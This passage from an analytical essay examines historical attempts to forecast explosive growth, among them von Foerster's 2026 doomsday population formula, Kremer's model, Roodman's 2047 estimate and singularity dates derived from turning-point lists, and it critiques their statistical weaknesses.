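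The method can also be tested on a century whose outcome is known. A forecaster in 1900 who extended the growth of the previous hundred years would have predicted scores for 2000 of about 572 in the West and 102 in the East. The Western forecast would have been more than a third too low, and the Eastern one too low by a factor of more than five. The forecaster would also have expected the West's lead to keep widening indefinitely. Industrialization had barely begun to affect the Eastern scores, so the earlier growth rate gave no sign of the faster growth that followed.

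The projection may also depend on Japan rather than China, the country people usually have in mind when they think of the East overtaking the West. Japan was the Eastern core in 1900, and it supplied the East's energy figure and largest city for 2000. Much of the growth that Morris extends to 2103 is therefore Japan's industrialization, which cannot happen again.

### Can one scale cover 16,000 years?

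Pomeranz lists admirers of the book, including Jared Diamond, Niall Ferguson and David Landes, and several harsh critics, including the historians Peer Vries and Ricardo Duchesne. Pomeranz himself finds Morris unpersuasive on most of the main points. But he accepts that a crude first index is better than none, and he can't think of four measurable traits that would clearly work better.

Some of the evidence is imprecise. Good energy statistics go back only to the early nineteenth century in the West and to the twentieth in the East. For earlier periods Morris combines archaeological finds with comparisons to better-documented societies, which he says involves constant guesswork. He replies that historians who use numbers at least have to state assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. They can also set rough limits without exact figures. No expert believes, for instance, that people in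 Egypt or Iraq used as much energy in 1000 CE as Americans do now. Morris says that some of the scores must be wrong, so the useful question is how wrong they are, and he invites other historians to propose better ones.

Pomeranz's main objection is that "power" would be a more accurate name than "social development" for what the scores measure, and better evidence would not answer it. The armies of eighteenth-century Prussia would have destroyed any Roman legion, but Prussians were not clearly better off than Romans. He also distinguishes affecting the world from controlling it. A society that transforms its surroundings unsustainably has the ability to wreck things, which is a strange kind of development. This matters for Morris's forecast, in which one of the two outcomes is a collapse he calls Nightfall, because the same activity could raise a society's score and bring that collapse closer.

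He also doubts that one scale can serve every era. Information technology is the clearest example, because clay tablets, printed books and computer networks share no natural unit. Morris sets the scale by the levels of 2000, so earlier information technology scores almost nothing. The East scores 0.01 points in 1300 BCE, about when the first known Chinese writing appears, and only 0.30 in 1900, after centuries of printing and the arrival of the telegraph. In 1800, a 6 percent difference in energy use between East and West amounts to more than two points, about seven times the East's entire gain in information technology from 1300 BCE to 1900.

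The index therefore measures different things in 1800 and 2000. Energy capture supplies 82 percent of the Western score in 1800 and 28 percent in 2000, while war-making and information technology together rise from less than 2 percent to 55 percent. Some of the upturn after 1800 is real, since energy use per person grew sixfold. The rest comes from the decision to give war-making and information technology half the points in 2000.

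Morris's replies deal with the past better than with the future. He argues that the traits rose and fell together through most of history, so any plausible set would give much the same curve. He concedes that this stopped being true after the Industrial Revolution, when small increases in energy use began to produce huge increases in military and computing power. He takes this as a reason to keep all four traits, but it also means that the traits no longer moved together in the period on which the forecast depends.

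A more radical objection is that history has no single direction to measure. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argued in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) that early peoples experimented with many kinds of society and did not follow a single path from small bands to cities. Some sites fit such a path badly. Foragers at Sungir in Russia buried a man and two children with thousands of mammoth ivory beads more than 30,000 years ago. Archaeologists usually expect such wealth in graves only from much later societies. On the coast of Peru, people who relied heavily on fishing built great stone-faced mounds around 3000 BCE, before they had pottery.

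Morris accepts that such sites are strange. He told 80,000 Hours that Sungir was the most extreme case, but he regards it as an anomaly in a pattern that otherwise holds. The index can't settle this disagreement because it omits both Sungir, which is far older than the first score, and early Peru, which belongs to neither East nor West. If Morris scored Sungir, it would probably get about four points for the energy its foragers used and nothing for the beads. That is a fair criticism of the index as a description of early societies, but it doesn't affect the 2103 date, which would be the same if the record began in 1900.

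## Population and output as curves that reach infinity

Morris's date of 2103 depends on scores from 1900 and 2000. Other forecasters fit one curve to two thousand years of history or more and calculate when it reaches infinity. The best-known date from this method is Friday, 13 November 2026, for world population. That day has passed, and there are about 8.3 billion people. The formula predicted population well for more than thirty years after its publication, and later forecasters have used similar mathematics to calculate dates that are still in the future.

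### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) suggested in *Doomsday* that human populations might grow differently from those of other animals because people can communicate. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers follow a logistic curve. People can form coalitions and copy one another's solutions, until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then grow faster than a small one.

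To test this, they searched the literature for estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They found 24, leaving out any that seemed merely to repeat another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The power is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent.

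The exact day was a joke, since the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Its decimal part does point to the middle of November, and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. The article also jokingly runs the formula backwards to date "Adam", when the population was one, and gets 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Another joke proposes sending the surplus population into space, though regrettably without a permit to return.

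Von Foerster and colleagues were serious about the argument from communication and the need to limit births. They answered pessimists who expected population to outrun the food supply by saying that technology had kept up for a hundred generations and would probably do so for at least three more, so their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death". They wanted society to keep its population steady with a control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat", which would cut the average family to just over two children.

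*Science* printed several letters in reply during 1961. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists them, along with a 1962 answer from von Foerster and colleagues on the difference between "projections" and "forecasts". Much of the dispute was about method. Demographers work from birth and death rates, usually for separate age groups and regions, and they expected growth to become stable. Von Foerster and colleagues used only the world total and argued that birth and death rates leave out people's ability to increase their resources by working together.

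In 1960, 66.87 years remained until the date when the formula gives an infinite population. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.79 billion people, 8 percent below the actual figure of about 3.02 billion. In 2020, only 6.87 years remained, and the same calculation gives 26.6 billion people, but the actual population was just under 8 billion.

### More people, more ideas

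Von Foerster and colleagues had a curve and a general idea about cooperation. The economist Michael Kremer turned that idea into a precise model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, more people produce more ideas, and more ideas allow more people to live. This account calls that cycle the people-and-ideas loop.

The model has three parts. Output depends on technology and on the number of people, who share a fixed amount of land:

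Y = A · p^α

Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number between 0 and 1. Because α is less than 1, doubling the population less than doubles output, and each person has less to live on.

Next, Kremer assumes with Malthus that population rises whenever income per person is above a subsistence level, ȳ, and falls whenever it is below. Population therefore settles where income equals ȳ:

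p = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two thirds, the outer power is 3, so a doubling of technology supports eight times as many people.

Finally, each person has the same small chance of inventing something. An invention costs the same however many people go on to use it, so a larger population makes more inventions and everyone can benefit from all of them. If g is the research productivity of one person,

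growth rate of technology = g · p

Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of population = (g / (1−α)) · p

The growth rate is proportional to population itself, which gives the simple hyperbola.

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back a million years. Population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BCE, by about 0.04 percent a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.07 percent a year from the year 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it grew by 2 percent a year. Kremer also estimated which power of population best predicts the growth rate and got 1.03, close to the 1 that the model requires. He advised readers to treat the exact figure with caution, and the oldest population estimates are very rough.

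The loop can also take the formula to infinity at a finite date under a weaker assumption about research. If every invention adds a fixed amount to technology, it makes a smaller percentage difference as technology advances. With α at two thirds, the growth rate of population would then rise with the two-thirds power of population, so growth would accelerate more gently.

A rising curve can have many causes, so Kremer looked for a test that did not depend on total world population. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, the sea flooded several land bridges and cut groups of people off from one another. If these groups started with similar technology and population densities, the largest regions had the most people and should have advanced fastest.

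The table compares four of these regions in about 1500, when Europeans were restoring contact. Kremer started every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre and set research productivity so that the model matched the Old World. The other three predictions follow from land area.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², estimated | People per km², Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
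| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmanians had neither, and they had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. Kremer took the Tasmanian evidence from Jared Diamond's *Discover* article "Ten Thousand Years of Solitude", which describes Tasmania's isolation as the longest known in human history. On Flinders Island, which has only 680 square kilometres of land, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off.

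Kremer calculates that the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. This overstates the evidence, because a large landmass also has more varied climates and more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order even if the number of inventors made no difference. The model also puts the population density of the Americas at less than a sixth of the estimated figure. Still, the Tasmanian case is hard to explain if technology advances at the same pace regardless of population, and the loss of bone tools suggests that a small group can struggle to keep the skills it already has.

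### How population left the curve

Kremer's fuller model explains why the acceleration stopped. The simple version assumes that population adjusts immediately to any improvement in technology. In reality the adjustment takes time, and as inventions came faster, population growth could no longer absorb all the gains, so income per person rose. Above a certain income, people tend to have fewer children, which weakened the part of the loop in which new wealth led to more people.

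The table shows how long the doomsday formula stayed accurate. The figures for 1960 to 1990 come from Kremer's data, and the figure for 1999 is a United Nations estimate.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 1999 | 6.64 | 6.00 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.06 |

For three decades the formula predicted too few people. Umpleby's 1987 letter in Science was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway between the article's publication and its predicted doomsday.

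The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction well before total population did. Population grew by 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s, when the formula predicted 1.6 percent, and by 1.8 percent in the 1980s, when it predicted 2.4 percent. The total stayed above the prediction for longer because the earlier surplus took years to disappear. This supports the demographers' argument about method, since a change in births shows up in the birth rate long before it noticeably changes the curve of total population.

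*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) examines data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, plotted the reciprocal of population, which follows a straight line when growth is hyperbolic, and found four phases.

| Period | Pattern of growth | Blow-up date if it had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BCE | Exponential, doubling about every 1,900 years | None |
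| 3000 BCE to 1700 CE | Faster than exponential | 3130 |
| 1700 to 2000 | Close to a simple hyperbola | 2030 |
| Since 2000 | Slowing towards a peak | None |

Von Foerster and colleagues were nearly right about the hyperbola but wrong to think that one formula covered the whole period since Christ. They claimed that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years, but on Yakovenko's figures, a prediction based on growth up to 1700 would have been about 1,100 years too late. The annual increase in population quadrupled around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. In support, he shows that carbon dioxide in the air rose almost in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. *Global population* (2024) also finds several changes of pattern since the Ice Age, including one at the fall of the Roman Empire.

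Yakovenko doesn't think the hyperbola could have lasted much longer. A hyperbola's growth times keep getting shorter, and he suggests that they can't fall far below a human lifetime. He replaces the blow-up with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

Yakovenko's formula for the slowdown already looks doubtful. It implies that population growth never exceeded about 1.6 percent a year, although the actual rate passed 2 percent in the 1960s, and that growth in 2026 is only 0.4 percent. The World Bank counted 8.06 billion people in 2023, and growth of a little under 1 percent a year since then brings the total to about 8.3 billion in late 2026. That exceeds his maximum four years before he expected the peak. He allows that the peak could come a decade or two late, which he considers a tiny error on the scale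 of human history.

The doomsday forecast was conditional. According to the article's subtitle, population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over the previous two thousand years. Strictly speaking, the miss shows that growth stopped following that pattern. But the fitted curve gave no indication of when this would happen, and neither its good match with the past nor the thirty years of success that followed made the predicted date more reliable.

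The failed forecast also shows that a larger and more capable population need not always grow faster. Technology kept pace with population, as von Foerster and colleagues expected, but people used much of the gain to become richer and had smaller families. The average family is now close to the size they recommended, mostly without controls like the peoplo-stat they proposed.

More ideas no longer lead to more people, but this doesn't affect the evidence that growth accelerated for thousands of years, or Kremer's claim that more people produce more ideas. Economic output could still keep accelerating if people turned new wealth into more research by some means other than population growth, which is why the later forecasts are not based on population alone.

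### Johansen and Sornette: 2052

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, compared world population with economic output from the year 0 to 1998 and with several stock indices. The two worked at UCLA's geophysics institute and had studied how materials crack and stock markets crash. Their longest stock index was the Dow Jones index of American shares, which researchers had extended back to 1790, a century before the index was created.

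They begin with the same kind of formula as von Foerster and colleagues, in which a quantity rises as a power of the time left before a blow-up date. On its own, this formula gives dates well after 2052, with 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P 500 stock index. They admit that simple fits to such noisy data can't locate the date reliably. If they fix the population date at 2030, 2040 or 2050, the power changes from 0.88 to 1.01 to 1.14, which makes the curve slightly steeper for each later date, and all three curves follow the general acceleration.

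To narrow the range, they add waves to the curve. The waves get shorter as the blow-up date approaches, and the time left shrinks by a factor of about 2.8 from one peak to the next. Similar waves occur in some physical systems before a sudden change, such as a material about to break. If the waves in the curve are real, their spacing helps to locate the date.

With the waves included, the best fit for population gives 2056, though another good fit gives 2079. Johansen and Sornette then repeated the calculation on eight versions of the population data, leaving out a few of the earliest or latest points. Seven versions gave similar results, from which they estimated 2052, plus or minus ten years. The eighth, which ended in 1970, differed significantly. For the Dow Jones, a more elaborate formula gave 2053.

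The match between population and shares, which the researchers regard as remarkable, is weaker evidence than it looks. The waves cut the error of the population fit to about a quarter, but they also add three adjustable numbers to a curve fitted to only a few points. The researchers rejected most of the Dow Jones fits because the waves had implausible values, leaving five. World output did not supply an independent date, because the curve could match the data reasonably well with the date set at 2040, 2050 or 2060. The Dow Jones fit also put the index at 36,000 to 40,000 by 2018 to 2020, but the index did not reach 36,000 until November 2021.

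Johansen and Sornette think their date, 2052, marks a change of regime, like a phase transition. They expect friction and the limited size of the Earth to smooth out the curves before anything becomes infinite. Population growth peaked around 1970, about eighty years before that date. They count this as a sign that the transition has begun, since eighty years is only 4 percent of the period they studied. This makes the forecast difficult to refute, because a slowdown long before 2052 counts in its favour. The date is also less useful to people alive now, because eighty years is most of a lifetime.

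Their scenarios for the new regime differ widely. Humanity might enter a severe recession as it exhausts the Earth, or settle into a balance with nature in which people value knowledge more than material wealth. Or it might colonize other planets and begin a new acceleration that ends centuries later.

Their most useful contribution to the argument may be a model in which population stays fixed. Knowledge, A, and capital, K, which means machines, buildings and other equipment, help each other to grow:

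yearly increase in A = b · A^θ · K^β

yearly increase in K = a · A^(1−α) · K^α

Here a and b are constants, α is again between 0 and 1, and θ and β measure how much existing knowledge and capital help research. If capital were fixed, knowledge would reach infinity only if θ were greater than 1. When both can grow, θ and β need only add up to more than 1. If both were 0.6, for example, each further percentage increase in knowledge would be harder to achieve, yet knowledge and capital would still reach infinity together.

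So a blow-up does not mathematically require a growing population. But Johansen and Sornette do not measure θ or β, and the result holds only if laboratories and equipment greatly increase research output even when the number of researchers stays the same.

### Roodman: 2047

David Roodman, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), asked how seriously to take such extrapolations. Most economists would expect world growth to settle at 2.5 percent a year or less this century, as population levels off and poorer countries catch up with richer ones. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) calls this an inside view because it relies on details of the present. Roodman built an outside view from the long record of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

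His preferred estimate uses figures from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The model says, roughly, that

growth rate = s · y^B + δ + random shock

where y is gross world product and s is a constant. The number B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy, and δ covers steady gains or losses that do not depend on size. If B were zero, growth would be exponential apart from the shocks. Roodman's estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the economy raises that part of the growth rate by nearly half.

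Roodman's model improves on earlier work mainly by including random shocks. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted a single curve and treated departures from it as errors. In Roodman's model, a shock can change the course of later history. For example, an epidemic might have delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, which would have affected everything afterwards. The model therefore gives a range of possible economic output for each date, and Roodman can check whether actual output stayed within it. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions.

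Starting from the economy of 2019, the model puts the median blow-up year at 2047, so half of the possible futures reach infinity by then. Roodman had hoped that randomness might make a blow-up avoidable, but if the model is right, the chance of never having one is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

Roodman agrees that infinite output is impossible, but he doesn't think that is reason to dismiss the result. In standard economic theory, accelerating growth is easy to explain, because ideas benefit everyone and a larger economy can invest more in finding them. Steady growth appears only if the economist assumes it. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year to 0.7, so steady population growth can't explain the steady growth in income. He concludes that two centuries of steady growth could be a temporary departure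 from a much longer acceleration, or the start of a lasting slowdown.

Roodman therefore treats infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks. Output might rise enormously, with AI the cause he considers most plausible, or it might collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for general readers, he adds an AI disaster to the ways growth could end and says that the tendencies towards explosion and collapse will probably mix.

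Recent growth fits a blow-up in 2047 rather badly. Without the random shocks and the constant δ, the time left before a blow-up is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 percent a year. At that rate, with B at 0.55, the blow-up would come about fifty years after 2019, around 2069. Moving B two standard errors up or down gives roughly 2061 or 2080.

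These dates are new calculations and much cruder than Roodman's, but they show how far the economy has fallen behind his curve. For a blow-up in 2047, growth should have been about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, and would need to be nearly 9 percent in 2026 and 15 percent by 2035. World growth is still nowhere near 9 percent, so it would have to rise very sharply within a few years to get on course for 2047.

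## Counting turning points from the origin of the galaxy to the present

Records of population and output begin with people, so they can't show whether the acceleration is older than humanity. Forecasters who want to include the history of life, or even of the galaxy, count turning points. These are events, such as the origin of life or of farming, that appear on big-history lists as the start of a new phase. Forecasters measure the gaps between successive events and calculate the year when the gaps would shrink to zero. Gaps of 800, 400, 200 and 100 years, for example, point to a date 100 years after the last event, just as the shrinking doubling times of a hyperbola point to its blow-up date.

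### Henry Adams in 1909

The American historian Henry Adams seems to have been the first to calculate such a date. In *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams (1909) looked for a physical law that would describe how human thought speeds up. He rejected the path of a comet falling toward the sun as a model because the comet accelerates too slowly. He estimated that the forces at society's command had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900. He then borrowed a "law of squares" from electricity and assumed that each phase of history moves at the square of the previous phase's speed. Each phase therefore lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years.

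| Phase | Length | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 years | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 years | 1900 |
| Electric | About 17.5 years | 1917 |
| Ethereal | About 4 years | 1921 |

Adams supposed that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. After that, it might stand still for a very long time, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as the change of water into vapour. He also considered a mechanical phase lasting until 2000, which moves that limit to about 2025.

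The method can't support the later date, impressive as it looks now, because the answer depends on the unit of time. A phase of 300 years is 3,600 months long. The square root of 3,600 is 60, which gives 60 months, or five years, so the electric phase would have ended in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay.

### Snooks, Kurzweil and Panov

In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (2017), Nazaretyan, a Russian psychologist who worked on big history, credits Graeme Snooks, Ray Kurzweil and Alexander Panov with independently discovering that evolution on Earth speeds up in a regular way. He adds that their curves all reach a singularity around the middle of this century, but the three came to quite different results.

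The Australian economist Snooks published *The Dynamic Society* in 1996. Korotayev (2018) points out in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* that Snooks never tried to calculate a singularity. According to Harper's *Fresh Look at the Global History* (2020), Snooks later argued that the true long-run trend is exponential. His work therefore supports acceleration but not a singularity.

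Kurzweil's 2005 book combines many authors' lists of key events in plots that show the time from each event to the next. One plot uses a list of 27 events by Theodore Modis, a forecaster in Geneva. The list runs from the first stars of the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago, to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which Modis dated to 1995. His sources included work by the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a timeline at the American Museum of Natural History. Both axes of the plot are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil called the trend exponential and did not calculate a blow-up date from it.

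Panov, a physicist in Moscow, presented his own list in November 2003. His twenty turning points run from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He also made the plot easier to analyse by converting each gap between turning points into a rate per year, so a gap of 100 years becomes a rate of 0.01. As the gaps shrink to zero, the rate rises to infinity, and a forecaster can fit a hyperbola to it directly.

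### Korotayev's two fits

Andrey Korotayev, who works on mathematical models of history at HSE University in Moscow, applied Panov's conversion to both lists. He published the results in 2018 and reissued them in 2025 as *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*. For Kurzweil's list he found

turning points per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year. In 1829, when 200 years remained, this gives about one turning point per century. In 29 CE it gives one per thousand years, and two billion years ago one per billion years.

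The formula fits with an R² of 0.9989. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect match. The best exponential curve reaches only 0.2755, so Kurzweil was wrong to call his plot exponential. Panov's list produced nearly the same formula.

| | Kurzweil's list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Turning points | 27 | 20 |
| First event | Milky Way, 10 billion years ago | Life, 4 billion years ago |
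| Constant | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| Power of the years left | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |
| Blow-up date | 2029 | 2027 |

Korotayev says the match astonished him. He had doubted such lists and still has many complaints about the choice and dating of events. He was also struck by the resemblance to von Foerster's population curve, which has almost the same power and blow-up date, though he thinks the closeness of the dates is largely a coincidence.

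The high R² is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rates in Kurzweil's list differ by a factor of more than 100 million and the fit uses their logarithms. A curve that missed a typical gap by a factor of two would still have an R² of about 0.985. The actual errors are much smaller, typically around 20 percent, but R² hardly changes when the blow-up date does. The next table repeats Korotayev's fit to the same events with the blow-up date fixed in advance. All the calculations except the one for 2029 are new.

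| Blow-up date | R² for Kurzweil's list |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.9986 |
| 2029 | 0.9989 |
| 2045 | 0.9989 |
| 2100 | 0.9984 |

The fit gives 2029 rather than 2000 only because the last gap between turning points is barely shorter than the one before it. Modis puts the discovery of DNA's structure 50 years after the cluster of modern physics, radio and the aeroplane, and the internet 45 years after that discovery. Without the last gap, the best date falls back to the early 2000s.

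### Why Panov got 2004

Panov had already calculated a date from his list, and it was 2004. He assumed that each phase is shorter than the one before by the same factor, and he numbered the turning points from zero:

tₙ = T − L / αⁿ

Here tₙ is the year of turning point n, T is the blow-up date, L is the 4 billion years since life began, and α is the factor by which the time left until T shrinks from one turning point to the next. The best fit was α = 2.67.

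This method uses each event's position in the list, so adding or removing one event renumbers every later one. Korotayev's method doesn't use these positions and instead compares each gap with the time left before the singularity. The two methods therefore give different weight to the long gaps at the end of the list. Panov's last gap, from 1950 to 1991, lasted 41 years. If every later gap were 2.67 times shorter than the one before, the remaining gaps would total about 25 years and end in 2016. Fitting the whole numbered sequence gives 2004, and fitting the rates gives 2027.

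The choice of method thus shifts the date by 23 years for the same list of turning points, and other assumptions shift it much further. Harper describes a model by Sergey Dobrolyubov that puts the singularity in 3930. Dobrolyubov accepts the general hyperbolic pattern but questions how fast it rises near the end.

### Infinity, an inflection point or a fork in the road

Korotayev does not expect turning points to become infinitely frequent. He believes their pace has already started to slow, as population growth did decades before its own blow-up date. He therefore interprets 2027 or 2029 as a sign of an inflection point, after which change continues but no longer speeds up. Modis similarly interprets his own list as part of an S-curve. But a hyperbola has no inflection point, so this interpretation depends on separate evidence that growth is slowing.

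Korotayev later told HSE University that a singularity, meaning a change from acceleration to slowdown, had already happened in 2018. He expected a new acceleration to begin in 2030 and another singularity in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years.

A more recent article uses the original dates to support a forecast about AI. Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025), in *Мир стоит на пороге эпохи технологической сингулярности* ("The world stands on the threshold of the era of technological singularity"), put the probability that human-level AI will arrive by 2027 to 2029 close to one, because these years coincide with the singularity in the evolutionary record. They expect a period of 15 to 20 years in which evolution could take different paths, and they hope that a close partnership of humans and AI will lead it along a good one. Human-level AI may well arrive by 2029, but the reason to think so is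 how capable AI models have become. The evolutionary curve adds almost no support, because it fits 2045 as well as 2029.

Nazaretyan interprets the singularity as a fork in the road, or "polyfurcation", that humanity will reach around the middle of the century. He describes three outcomes:

- decline, in which civilization and eventually life itself disappear from Earth
- a long period of stability at the present level of complexity, which he thinks would end in collapse sooner or later
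- a breakthrough, in which intelligence spreads beyond Earth and begins to shape the cosmos

Nazaretyan thought the outcome depends on self-restraint. According to his "law of techno-humanitarian balance", a society with more powerful weapons and tools needs stronger cultural limits on aggression, and societies that fail to develop them destroy themselves. He was encouraged by the years 2000 to 2010, when violence killed about 500,000 people a year out of nearly seven billion, the lowest rate he knew of, but he believed the situation had worsened since 2011. The astronomer Martin Rees had put civilization's chance of surviving the century at 50 percent, and by 2017 Nazaretyan thought this too optimistic.

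This is a serious argument about dangerous technology, but it doesn't depend on the curve, because weapons would require restraint whether or not turning points were speeding up. The curve adds only the timing, and Nazaretyan's mid-century date is later than the dates Panov and Korotayev calculated.

### Would any list give the same answer?

The main objection to all these dates is that the acceleration may come from remembering recent events in more detail. The writer Kevin Kelly makes this point in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay from The Technium that he reposted twenty years later. Kurzweil's plot stopped about thirty years before the present, and when the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, the singularity fell at the time he was writing. Kelly argues that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, he would have found a singularity in 1800.

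A short derivation shows when this is true. Suppose that an author writing in year W chooses events evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each event is r times as old as the next. If one event is a years old, the next is a/r years old, and the gap between them is

a − a/r = a · (r − 1)/r

The rate is 1 divided by the gap. Since a is the same as W − t, this gives

turning points per year = C / (W − t), where C = r/(r − 1)

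This is Korotayev's formula, with a power of exactly 1 and a blow-up date in the year of writing. If each event is twice as old as the next, C is 2, close to the constants he found for both lists. The derivation uses no facts about history, so an author who chose events this way would get a hyperbola even if important changes had happened at a steady pace for 10 billion years.

Authors probably do choose events roughly like this, because recent events leave more records and people tend to judge differences by ratio (the Weber–Fechner law). For example, a century seems long in modern history but negligible in the age of the dinosaurs.

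The lists give disproportionate weight to recent events. Modis uses a single entry, dated 430 million years ago, for the Cambrian explosion, the spread of plants onto land, and the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, but gives the transistor and the internet separate entries 45 years apart. Panov gives the collapse of the Communist bloc, which happened only twelve years before his talk, the same status as the extinction of the dinosaurs.

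If the objection is right, each blow-up date should fall near the year its author made the list. The table includes a calculation by the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko, who used a different method and also concluded that evolution was slowing down.

| List and calculation | Year of list | Blow-up date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, mechanical phase ends in 1900 | 1909 | 1921 | 12 years later |
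| Adams, mechanical phase ends in 2000 | 1909 | 2025 | 116 years later |
| Grinchenko | 2001 | 1981 | 20 years earlier |
| Modis's list in Kurzweil's book, Korotayev's fit | 2002 | 2029 | 27 years later |
| Panov's list, Panov's method | 2003 | 2004 | 1 year later |
| Panov's list, Korotayev's fit | 2003 | 2027 | 24 years later |

Every date except Adams's 2025 falls within thirty years of when its list was made, although most of the lists cover billions of years. We would expect this if the objection is right, but also if a real singularity were due in the 2020s, since most of the lists date from around 2000. Lists from other centuries could distinguish the two explanations, but Adams made the only early one here, and his dates follow from a rule he assumed in advance.

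Korotayev's dates come more than twenty years after the lists, whereas the derivation predicts no delay. Defenders could cite this difference, but dates with no delay fit the data almost as well. Fixing the date for Panov's list at 2003 lowers R² only from 0.9991 to 0.9988, and the earlier table shows a similarly small change for Kurzweil's list.

A better test would use turning points that happened after the authors finished their lists. Counting from Modis's last event in 1995, Korotayev's formula puts the next ones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Someone impressed by AI could probably find a candidate for each year, but a sceptical historian might reject all four. The test can't confirm or refute the formula without a rule, set in advance, for what counts as a turning point.

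### How independent are the lists?

In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?* (2020), Korotayev accepts that the Weber–Fechner effect can produce a hyperbola but concludes that the pattern in these two lists comes mainly from real acceleration.

His best evidence is that Modis and Panov arrived at the same curve without knowing about each other's lists. Panov first read Modis's article in 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. Their original lists had no sources in common. Modis relied on Western works in English, and 18 of Panov's 30 sources were Russian works published in Russia. They also chose different events, and only the origin of life has about the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten turning points and Panov has seven, and few of them match.

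This rules out copying, but the objection is about a habit that two people can share independently. Both authors looked back from almost the same year and knew recent periods in more detail. The differences between the lists may even count against Korotayev. If the curve came from the events themselves, we would expect two careful authors to identify many of the same events. When they choose different events and still get the same curve, the way they space their choices becomes a more likely explanation.

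Panov's list is also less independent of earlier ideas about acceleration than the comparison with Modis suggests. His sources included an article by the physicist Sergei Kapitza on hyperbolic population growth, a work by Nazaretyan, and a history of the world by Igor Diakonov. Korotayev (2017) calls the 2004 result the "Panov–Diakonov singularity" in his slides *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*. These sources do not make the list wrong, but some of the scholars who supplied its periods had already concluded that history was accelerating.

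Researchers disagree about whether the pattern is real. In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire describe a book they edited in which some contributors see a trend toward a technological singularity, others see an S-curve, and others see no pattern.

The strongest reply to the objection uses population data, which don't depend on anyone's choice of events. Korotayev reports calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that world population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between one of Panov's turning points and the next, at least during the human part of the list. If population grows hyperbolically and each turning point follows the same percentage increase, the gaps between turning points must shrink by that factor too. Panov found that they shrink by a factor of 2.67. Early population estimates are rough, and the argument doesn't cover the billions of years before humans, but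 it gives a reason to think the acceleration in the last part of the list is partly real.

Fomin's rule also implies that the acceleration is over, because the next turning point would never come. That turning point would require world population to grow by another factor of 2.8, from about 5.3 billion in 1990 to about 15 billion, far above the peak that the United Nations expects.

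## The view that acceleration is ending

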